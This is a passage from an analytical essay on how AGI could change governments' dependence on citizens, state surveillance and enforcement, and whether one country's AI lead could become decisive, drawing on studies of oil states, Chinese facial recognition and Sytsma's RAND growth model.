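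Their version of the model adds repression as an option. The elite extends the vote only if repression would cost it more than democracy would over the long run. If democracy cost each member of the elite 4 a year, its long-run cost at the same discount rate would be 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80, so they would extend the vote only if repression cost more than 80. Anything that lowers the cost of repression, as AI might, reduces the number of cases in which an elite shares power.

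Aidt and Franck studied the 1832 reform constituency by constituency and found that political violence affected the general election of 1831, which gave reformers the majority they needed. When members of Parliament then voted on the bill, peaceful meetings, demonstrations and petitions influenced them, but violence had no measurable effect. A government that could stop every riot would therefore still have faced some of the pressure for reform, although some MPs may have seen a large, orderly crowd as a warning.

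Acemoglu and Robinson also discuss three rival explanations: elites came to believe in wider rights, competing factions wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform to improve its own position. They think all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but that the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to the poor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The more weight these explanations deserve, the less the dependence argument explains. Changed beliefs might survive automation, and parties that benefit from winning over new groups of voters might keep doing so.

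### Needed, but without rights

Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats who needed educated workers invested in schools, and democracy followed about two generations later. Acemoglu and Robinson focus on land reform in the same two countries. Both governments redistributed farmland around 1950 because they feared communism, and South Korea redistributed half of all its agricultural land. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this reduced unrest and helped to delay democracy. The two accounts can both be right, but together they suggest that a threat produced the first concession and that the need for skilled labour took effect slowly.

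In many cases, rulers have also needed people's labour badly and given them little in return. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, peasants in England gained better terms, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually imposed harsher serfdom. Today foreign workers do most of the private-sector work in several Gulf monarchies and cannot vote there. Workers seem to gain leverage only when they can withhold their labour without being deported or shot. Premise 1 is therefore too simple, because being needed helps people who can already organise or leave.

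Soldiers are a stronger case, because a state that trains and arms its people also makes them harder to ignore. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage followed tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries. Top tax rates on income and inheritance rose steeply in countries that raised mass armies for the world wars, and much less in countries that stayed out. Wider voting rights alone had little effect. They argue that once governments had conscripted the poor, voters were persuaded that governments should also take more of the wealth of the rich.

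That result fits evidence from before the First World War that the vote did not reliably produce a generous state by itself. In *Democratization and the Size of Government*, Aidt and Jensen found that wider voting rights in Western Europe between 1820 and 1913 went with higher spending per head. Revenue per head fell and then rose as more people could vote, but further tests suggested that the vote might not have caused this, and countries differed a good deal.

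The decline of mass armies is a rare case of technology ending a government's need for people. Missiles and precision weapons reduced the value of large conscript armies, and the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973. Since then, many countries have cut top tax rates sharply, as one would expect if high taxes on the rich had been compensation for other people's military service. These countries also had other reasons to cut taxes. But no established democracy took the vote away from men because it no longer needed them as infantry.

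### What oil states show

Political scientists have long studied oil-rich countries to learn what happens when rulers do not need taxpayers. They use the term "rentier state" for a government that gets most of its income from oil or other natural resources. Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared how democratic 113 states were between 1971 and 1997 with the size of their oil exports relative to their economies, allowing for income and other differences. Oil exporters were less democratic, both in the Middle East and outside it. Ross found some support for two explanations: that low taxes and generous spending reduce demands for a say in government, and that oil revenue pays for repression.

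In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. A weak state, for example, might be both undemocratic and unable to develop anything except its oil fields. Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and checked whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. On average, countries did not, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

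Who kept the oil profits may partly explain the disagreement. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980. Before the nationalisations of the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit, so many governments depended on their citizens more than the value of their oil would suggest. AI profits now also go mainly to private companies. If that continues, AGI may at first produce rich companies and a government that needs them, and the government would resemble a rentier state only after it had secured a large share of the profits.

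Oil-rich autocracies also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which seems to conflict with these figures.

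Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers everywhere want to stay in power and spend according to the threats they see. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and his response included building roads, clinics and schools. Oman's people therefore received a great deal from a ruler who did not need their taxes, but they gained no real say in government. Their leverage again came from the possibility of revolt. Drago and Laine's claim that a government with AGI would neglect its people therefore depends on the government being safe from its people as well as financially independent of them.

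Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to run their ministries and armies. Even the most extreme oil state is therefore a milder case than the one they predict, so evidence from oil states can neither confirm nor rule out their prediction.

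Norway is the usual counterexample. It had competitive elections, working courts and an honest civil service before it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Existing institutions clearly matter. But Norway has kept taxing wages heavily, and it still needs Norwegians to do almost everything else that keeps the country running. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall while it still depends on its citizens. Venezuela, which had weaker institutions and relied more on oil, held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy broke down.

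### Whether votes would outlast the leverage

An elected government has a reason to serve people even if it needs nothing from them except their votes. Retired people pay little tax on wages and are mostly too old for military service, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies, because pensioners vote. If votes count in a country where nobody works, politicians could in principle compete to offer the whole population more, as they do with pensioners.

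Defenders of the dependence argument can reply that pensioners live among workers, who expect to grow old themselves and would object if the state abandoned their parents. Once AI did the work, the electorate as a whole would have no such allies. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in form while politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. They also expect governments to have less to lose by reducing citizens' rights, since a government that angered its people would lose little revenue and few useful workers.

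Somebody still has to want to reduce those rights, and people in government rarely all want the same thing. An opposition party gains by promising to restore whatever the government has taken away. Officials may want courts that protect them from the next leader. Even a ruling elite whose members distrust one another can prefer elections to the risk of losing everything in a purge. These incentives don't depend on the economic value of ordinary people, but they do depend on no single faction controlling the AI that runs the state. The coup argument is therefore more worrying for an established democracy than the loss of tax revenue, because a faction that took over could end political competition before the slow pressures described by Kulveit and colleagues had done much damage.

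Ownership might replace work as a source of leverage. The landed families who dominated British politics in the eighteenth century owed their influence to land rather than labour. If citizens owned shares in AI companies, or in a public fund that held them, the government would again tax their income, and they would have money to spend on parties, newspapers and lawsuits. But landowners also commanded the local militia and sat as magistrates, so they could defend their property themselves, whereas shareholders would rely on the state to enforce their claims.

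State payments protect people less than owning shares does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments hand out the wealth that AI creates, people will depend more on the government just as it depends less on them. A ruler who can stop a household's income has a power over it that an employer in a competitive labour market lacks. Rules that make the payments hard to stop would help as long as courts could enforce them.

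The order in which AI replaced people would make a large difference. If AI took over most office jobs twenty years before machines could replace soldiers and police, citizens would lose much of their economic leverage, but elections would still work and troops could still refuse to fire. Citizens would have time to vote themselves shares in the AI economy and to decide who may give orders to automated forces. If a government automated its security forces first, people might still have their jobs and pay most of the taxes, but joining a strike would be much more dangerous.

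## What a government with AGI could see, decide and enforce

Even a government that no longer needed its people's work would have to find out what they were doing, decide how to respond and carry out its decisions. Every government does part of this badly. It collects more than it can read, its officials use their own judgement, its orders change as they pass through the ranks, and it enforces most laws only some of the time. Citizens complain about these limits but owe some of their freedom to them.

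### Four limits on every government so far

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees in 1989, and even more informants, in a country of 16 million people. It left behind more than 100 kilometres of files, far more than its officers could compare or remember. A modern state can collect much more. If 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, and each message has 20 words, they write 40 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the state would need more than 330,000 full-time readers. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a language model could read everything for about $53,000 a day, so cost would no longer prevent a government from reading all the messages it can obtain.

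Working out who is a threat is harder. Suppose 5,000 of the 50 million are organising against the government, and a system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It finds 4,950 of the organisers but also flags about 500,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is an organiser. The police must then either arrest many harmless people or demand stronger evidence and miss some of the organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that predictive control forces autocrats to choose which vulnerability to expose, which produces cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening, as in China. AGI would ease the problem because it could investigate each of the half-million cases as a detective would, though it would still find nothing on people who had kept their plans to themselves.

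Bullock and colleagues describe this limit using the political scientist James C. Scott's term "legibility", meaning how far a state can measure its society. They expect citizens to use AGI to make themselves less legible, for example with intricate financial structures or synthetic identities. Electronic payments have already made some economies more legible, helping to suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers new options. A government would probably keep the advantage over people who use ordinary commercial AI to hide, since it could order the supplier to hand over its records.

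Officials use their judgement because no rule fits every case. In 2023 the US government began an inventory of its own uses of AI, which eventually listed more than 1,000. According to Bullock and colleagues, most of these produced or simplified data, or advised an official, and none was an agent that handled varied, complex tasks by itself. Researchers had recommended letting AI decide alone only when a decision was clear, repeatable and fairly simple. By definition, AGI could weigh an unusual case as well as a good official, so the difficulty of a decision would no longer be a reason to keep a person in the job. Bullock and colleagues expect that governments would then give most tasks to AI by default. They add that nobody can punish an AI for a bad decision the way they could punish a person.

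Officials at each level of a hierarchy carry out only part of what the level above intended. If each of six levels carries out 90 per cent, only about 53 per cent of the minister's intention reaches the public. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, because the people who do the work have aims of their own. The political scientist Truex suggests in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* that AI might reduce the problem in surveillance, where governments now depend on human watchers. A system that passed instructions to copies of itself would lose much less. But the copies would also repeat its errors, whereas thousands of officials rarely make the same mistake at once. The ruler would also have to trust that the system pursued the goals he gave it, and researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that.

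AGI alone would change enforcement least, because somebody still has to make the arrest. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that seeing is different from enforcing, and that a regime's agents can shirk, defect or disobey. But AGI might handle enforcement entirely for offences that a government can punish with a letter or a blocked bank account. Suppose the police catch one speeding driver in a hundred and fine her $100. Speeding then costs drivers an average of $1 each time. If AI caught every speeding driver, the same fine would make the law a hundred times harsher without the legislature changing it.

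Bullock and colleagues call this "perfect enforcement" and give an example from 2022, when the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do the same at empty junctions, and police officers can choose to ignore it. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, as legislators might have to repeal laws that were tolerable only because enforcement was lenient. An autocrat might prefer to keep such laws, because a complete record of everyone's small offences would let him legally punish only his opponents.

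### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty needs a state and a society that are each strong enough to check the other. Using Hobbes's name for the state, they call one that is too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", and one that is strong enough to suppress society a "despotic Leviathan". Few countries have stayed in the corridor between the two.

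Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to AGI. They argue that the corridor is narrow partly because the state and society both keep trying to expand their power. The right balance also differs from country to country, which makes institutions hard to import. New technology can upset that balance, as industrialisation did when factory work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining.

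AGI could upset the balance in either direction. A government could use it to strengthen surveillance and control, pushing the country towards the despotic Leviathan. If companies and citizens adopted it faster than ministries did, the state might become unable to govern them. Bullock and colleagues offer no way to measure how close a country is to either outcome, so their framework cannot be used to predict which will happen. It is more useful for tracing how the change would come about through officials' decisions (the micro level), the structure of agencies (the meso level) and the ways citizens tell a government what to do (the macro level).

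### A benefit claim, a licensing agency and a vote

The United States pays low-income workers a benefit, the Earned Income Tax Credit, through the tax system. The tax agency's software opens audits of these claims automatically, because the returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Claimants therefore face a high audit rate, especially Black single mothers. Suppose a mother's son spends half the week with his grandmother, and his school has the grandmother's address. Fixed rules might flag the mismatch as possible fraud, while a good caseworker would phone the mother and settle the matter in ten minutes. AGI could phone every claimant and also audit the complicated returns of the rich, which Bullock and colleagues hope would make audits fairer.

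The same change would make it easier to treat claimants badly on purpose. A minister who wants to cut payments by a tenth today needs thousands of caseworkers to cooperate, and some of them will object or talk to a journalist. With a single system, a few people could change one instruction and apply it to every claim the next morning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a crude version of this. Software spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded money from those whose averages did not match what they had reported. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. AGI would probably not make that mistake, but a government could use it to carry out the same policy deliberately.

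At the meso level, AGI would change who works in an agency and who can question its orders. Scholars of public administration use the term "system-level bureaucracy" for an agency in which software makes routine decisions and few or no officials deal with the public. Suppose a licensing agency that makes 10,000 decisions a day replaces its 2,000 staff in twenty regional offices with an AI system and fifty supervisors. In the kind of arrangement that Bullock and colleagues describe, one AI agent reviews the licensing rules, another checks the case law, a third contacts outside parties, and a person approves or rejects the combined recommendation. Each supervisor would have 200 recommendations a day to review, with less than two and a half minutes for each. The agency would still formally have human oversight, but it would no longer have twenty regional directors who could question an order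 from the capital.

Bullock and colleagues think such centralisation may be the most important danger inside government. If people can control AGI, a very small number of them will end up making the decisions unless someone deliberately builds in other sources of input. The paper also describes a design in which AI agents fill the separate offices of a traditional bureaucracy. These offices would check each other only if different people controlled them. An AI that reviewed licences for a court, for instance, would be a check on the licensing agency if the agency could not change the AI's instructions. The paper recommends privacy-protecting technology and hybrid agencies in which human officials remain responsible for judgement.

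The macro level concerns elections, consultations and other feedback. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes government as a loop in which institutions take in public input, process it and respond, then receive more. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could comment or vote on their behalf. They suggest that if your twin represented your interests correctly in 99 per cent of cases, it would be reasonable to let it stand in for you when you lacked the time or knowledge. Citizens could then give their views on thousands of questions that they now leave to representatives.

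Whether 99 per cent accuracy is good enough depends on the pattern of errors. If 20 million citizens vote through their digital twins, 200,000 twins vote wrongly. Random errors would mostly cancel out. But if every twin ran on the same company's model and the errors all favoured one side, a proposal with 50.9 per cent support would end up with 49.9 per cent and lose. Bullock and colleagues cite research in which language models simulated simple ballots fairly consistently under certain voting rules, but they acknowledge that today's models fall well short of digital twins. They also worry about dignity, because people who leave politics to a proxy may give up their chance to take part in it.

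### Evidence from China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. It used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

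Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather. They used an algorithm to find the combinations of thunder, rain and other conditions that best predicted unrest, then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where the police already owned more AI. The table gives changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies.

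| What changed | What Beraja and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Unrest rose by one standard deviation | Police purchases of AI rose by 0.20 in the next quarter, or by 0.35 to 0.38 when only weather-related unrest counted |
| The police's existing stock of AI was one standard deviation higher | The effect of the weather on unrest was a quarter smaller |
| The combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras was one standard deviation higher | The effect was half as large |
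| The police had more cameras, without regard to AI | No effective reduction in unrest |
| Other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had more AI | No clear reduction |

The result for cameras alone fits the earlier point about reading, since footage has little use until a person or a machine reviews it. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. So AI may already have reduced the number of people whose obedience the government needs, though Lian's objection still applies to those who remain.

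The reduction of a quarter is less certain than it looks. In the simplest version of the test, the result passes only a lenient standard of statistical significance, but the evidence is stronger when the researchers adjust for differences in population. The places that bought more AI may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition is also a narrow tool that helps the police find people, so the study provides little evidence about AI that decides cases or runs agencies.

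Its other main finding is that within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Many of these were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression was helping to pay for better AI, which the police could then buy. At least in this industry, a government's technical advantage over its citizens could therefore grow without any new decree.

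### Whether AGI would tell a dictator the truth

Autocrats have trouble learning what is happening in their countries, because the people who know have reasons to lie. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI may make this worse. When China's central government promoted local officials for economic growth, many manipulated the figures. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, officials in Wuhan punished the doctor who first reported the outbreak and kept telling Beijing there were no new cases. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people into city apartments to improve the statistics. An AI that learns from such records will repeat their errors, and may make them look objective. Democracies have biased data too, but voters, journalists and opposition parties can point out the problems this causes.

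People who fear punishment hide what they think, so an AI that learns from their words has less information about their views. Eddie Yang's study of the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), tested this idea with an experiment and data on Chinese censorship. Yang found that AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more repression, that the drop was larger in a crisis, and that more data did not easily fix it. These findings can be consistent with Beraja and colleagues' results on facial recognition, because people can hide their opinions much more easily than their faces.

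*Spirals of Delusion* came out shortly before ChatGPT and deals with systems that learn a particular task from a particular dataset. AGI could do more to check what officials tell it. It could compare a province's growth figures with satellite pictures and electricity use, or phone ten thousand villagers to ask whether they still live in their villages. It would have been harder for local officials in Wuhan to hide an outbreak from a system that read hospital records directly, unless the hospitals had falsified those too.

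It would be harder to learn what frightened citizens think. Villagers who know that the government is calling will say that everything is fine. AGI could learn something from what they buy, where they go and how people elsewhere behaved under similar rulers, but it would still have to guess how they would act if they stopped being afraid. It can't detect a decision that people have not yet made. In 1989, many East Germans did not know how many of their neighbours were ready to march until they saw them in the street.

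A ruler who was willing to hear bad news would gain much more from AGI than one who wasn't, as is already true of human advisers. Someone has to build the system so that it can report that a policy has failed, and an official who builds such a system for a dictator takes a risk. The dictator could keep an uncensored version for himself and give everyone else a censored one, but his ministers and generals would then work with worse information than he had.

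### States that cannot keep up

AGI could also make a government weaker. Suppose a planning office has twenty officials and handles 2,000 appeals a year. Residents and developers start using AI agents, which can write a competent appeal in a minute at almost no cost, and the number of appeals rises to 200,000 a year. The office would need 2,000 officials to keep up at the old pace. Until it hires them or buys its own AI, the queue grows and the rules go unenforced. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* lists a "congested bureaucracy" as one of seven threats and notes that AI changes the cost of taking part in public decisions.

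Some of this would be good for citizens. Truex points out that civil society can use AI too. Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to make it easier for people to negotiate and coordinate, so that ten thousand tenants with small complaints might organise as effectively as one large landlord. The same tools could help someone organise an insurgency or manipulate an election. If the state could not respond, people would have to rely on whoever was strongest locally for protection, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson do not think a weak state makes people free.

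Governments also lack knowledge of the technology. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) observes that a regulator can require transparency without being able to tell whether a system is transparent. A state may therefore have legal authority over AI but no practical way to check whether anyone obeys it. Public bodies often lack the staff and equipment to use advanced AI well, while private firms adopt it readily. Poorer countries are worst off because they also depend on infrastructure that others control. The paper's argument is conceptual and does not measure how far any government has fallen behind, but present practice fits its description. OpenAI, for example, defines the risk levels for its own models and decides which level each model has reached. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for the government but relies on companies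 to give it access voluntarily.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes some AI systems as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and companies. This claim is about what the systems do and doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. It draws attention to a real gap in the law. When a court reviews an agency's decision, it usually asks what reasons the official had, and the rules for answering assume that the official is human. But for now, a company or an agency decides where to use each system and can switch it off. Calling the AI a separate power could make it harder to hold that company or agency responsible.

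The corridor has only two sides, the state and society, and companies count as part of society. This leaves out the possibility, important for AGI, that a company gains power over the state but does not use it to protect citizens. Such a company may refuse to let the government use its models for surveillance, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, or it may sell surveillance to any ministry that pays.

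## Whether a lead in AGI would last

AGI could give every government new powers over its own people at the same time, but a lead over other governments matters only until they catch up. Other countries caught up with the pioneers of steam power and nuclear weapons, so anyone who expects AGI to be different has to explain why this lead would grow rather than shrink.

The most detailed attempt to assess whether a lead would last is Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Sytsma calls an economic advantage decisive when feedback within the economy keeps widening it and the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in the time that matters. He adapts the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sytsma's version concerns only income, and he leaves open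 whether a much richer country could coerce others.

### Three gaps that feed one another

Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much more each unit of work produces in the leading bloc. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses AI across its economy. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, such as chips, data centres and electricity. Each gap is a natural logarithm, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader is ahead by a factor of two, and 4.6 by a factor of a hundred.

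Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The change in the technology gap, x, depends on the leader's head start, the gap's current size, and how much AI the leader runs, because developers learn from use. The deployment gap, z, grows when the leader's technology is better, but grows more slowly when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. The hardware gap, h, grows with the income gap, y, because a richer bloc can build more. If investment responds quickly, y equals x + z when hardware is plentiful and x + h when it is scarce.

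| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tries | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 | None |
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast past research lost its value; estimates of an intelligence explosion |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
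| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | How much use improves the technology | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
| μ | How much of an income lead goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From cloud spending in 2025 to a wartime effort |

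The sign of λx matters most. If it is −0.14 and nothing else affects the lead, the logarithm of the lead halves every five years, so technology that is twice as good as a rival's is only 1.4 times as good five years later. If λx is +0.1, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen. Sytsma uses a positive λx to represent an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI does the research that improves it.

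### When a gap widens by itself

A lead can also grow while λx is negative and the follower is steadily copying the leader's technology. Suppose hardware is plentiful, the head start is over, and the leader has a deployment gap of 1. Use of the technology adds β to the technology gap every year, while copying removes a fixed share of that gap. The two balance when the technology gap reaches β divided by the size of λx. A technology gap of that size then supports a deployment gap of its own, larger by a factor of ρ divided by the size of λz. If the deployment gap that comes out of this loop is greater than the 1 that went in, the lead grows with every round. That happens when

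β × ρ > λx × λz.

The left side is the strength of the feedback and the right side is the strength of catching up. (Both λs are negative here, so their product is positive.)

When hardware is scarce, wider deployment has to wait for more chips and power, and the loop runs through income instead. A hardware gap improves the technology, better technology raises income, and income pays for more hardware. Extra hardware also raises income directly, which offsets some of the rate at which the hardware gap closes. The lead then widens by itself when

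β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

Sytsma illustrates the model with four invented futures, which he calls archetypes, each beginning with a six-month lead. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and followers catch up fast. In the "development flywheel", copying is also fast, but use and quality strongly reinforce each other. The "stable gap" lies between the two.

| Archetype | Hardware plentiful: βρ against λx × λz | Hardware scarce: βμ against λx × (λh + μ) | What happens |
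|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | The gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | The gap would widen, but scarce hardware keeps it bounded |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | The gap widens |

In the fourth archetype, an intelligence explosion, λx is 0.1. The technology gap reinforces itself, so it grows whatever the other values are.

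A shortage of chips can therefore decide the outcome, as it does in the stable gap. Even then the follower catches up slowly, because with those values the logarithm of the gap takes about 32 years to halve. In the flywheel, a shortage only slows the leader down. The logarithm of its lead would double about once a year with unlimited hardware and about every four and a half years when chips are scarce.

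The hardware loop also needs a great deal of money. With middling values for the other parameters (λx at −0.15, λh at −0.2 and β at 0.5), the two sides of the second condition are equal when μ is about 0.046. On Sytsma's scale, that means investing an extra 4.6 per cent of national income in AI infrastructure every year. World spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, his benchmark for the bottom of the range, was about 0.4 per cent of world output. A government that wanted this kind of lead would probably need a national AI project on the scale of a rearmament programme.

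### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. In about 20 per cent of the runs, the lead eventually disappeared. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get that far ahead in two decades.

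A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common. With fast investment, the gap appeared in 46 per cent of runs after a three-month head start and 62 per cent after a two-year one. The length of the head start barely changed the share of runs that converged, because the feedback and the rate of catching up determine whether a lead grows.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and two through the flywheel alone. In a summary article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years for runs with an explosion, though some took only three, and about 14.5 years for runs without one.

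These percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose more than they reflect the world. He draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the runs, about 2,500, should have an intelligence explosion built in. Dividing his totals between the runs with an explosion and those without gives roughly the following.

| Outcome after 20 years | With an explosion (about 2,500 runs) | Without one (about 1,500 runs) |
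|---|---|---|
| The gap is on course to close | 0% | 56% |
| The gap is widening but below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| The gap has reached 100-fold | 78% | 5.5% |

Someone who gives an explosion a one-in-five chance and accepts the rest of the model should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20 per cent (0.2 × 78 + 0.8 × 5.5). Across all the runs, the figure is 51 per cent.

The leads in the middle row are also smaller than the word "decisive" suggests. In the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Rich countries already differ by that much without one dominating another.

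Another weakness is that the values for β and ρ have no empirical precedent, as Sytsma acknowledges. At the middle of both ranges, β × ρ is 0.25, while the largest value that λx × λz can take without an explosion is 0.108. The ranges therefore make it very likely that use and quality reinforce each other faster than the follower can catch up, and in most runs only a shortage of hardware can stop this. A β of 0.5 is a strong assumption, because it means that a leader that uses AI 2.7 times as intensively as its rival gains another 65 per cent in quality over that rival every year from that experience alone.

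The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the AI does what its operators want. It leaves out alliances and ordinary trade between the blocs. Sytsma tried a version in which AI replaces people only partly and found that a decisive advantage was still possible. He also notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

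### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma reran the 100-fold cases with the follower acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and its ability to build infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures.

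Without an explosion, strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap in 92.8 per cent of cases, and even medium denial prevented it in 67.5 per cent. With an explosion, strong denial prevented the gap in only 11.5 per cent of cases and delayed it by little more than a year in the rest. Containment did much worse, preventing the gap in 19.3 per cent of cases without an explosion and under 1 per cent with one.

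The contrast depends partly on how strong Sytsma makes the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx averages about 0.25 in runs with an explosion, so most of the self-acceleration remains. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have done better, if such a policy exists. The result for cases without an explosion is based on only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the explosion cases, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early and much less often if it began later. In the other cases, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, so a follower that can act forcefully has some time to find out what is happening before acting.

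Such a follower needs something that the leader can't easily replace. China processes most of the world's rare earths, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but most countries have nothing comparable. Today's best-known example of denial is also by the leader rather than a follower, with the United States restricting the chips that China can buy. In this model, such restrictions widen the hardware gap.

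### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives a different reason why a lead in AGI might last. At present, a country can't use extra output to produce more people. With AGI and capable robots, it could use that output to build more workers, which would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

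In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output starts at Y₀, then after t years it is

Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where k is a constant. Take two countries with outputs of 30 and 10, which at first grow at 3 per cent and 1 per cent a year. After 30 years their outputs are 300 and about 14, and a threefold lead has become a 21-fold one. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the lead would still be threefold. The formula gives infinite output shortly after year 33, so it can describe only a period before some physical limit takes over.

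Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore reasons that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

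No country can make everything it needs, and chip production in particular spans many countries. Davidson thinks a leading country could still cut itself off, or withdraw gradually, because very fast growth would soon make up the loss. He also considers whether partners would refuse to take part for fear of being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal players can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

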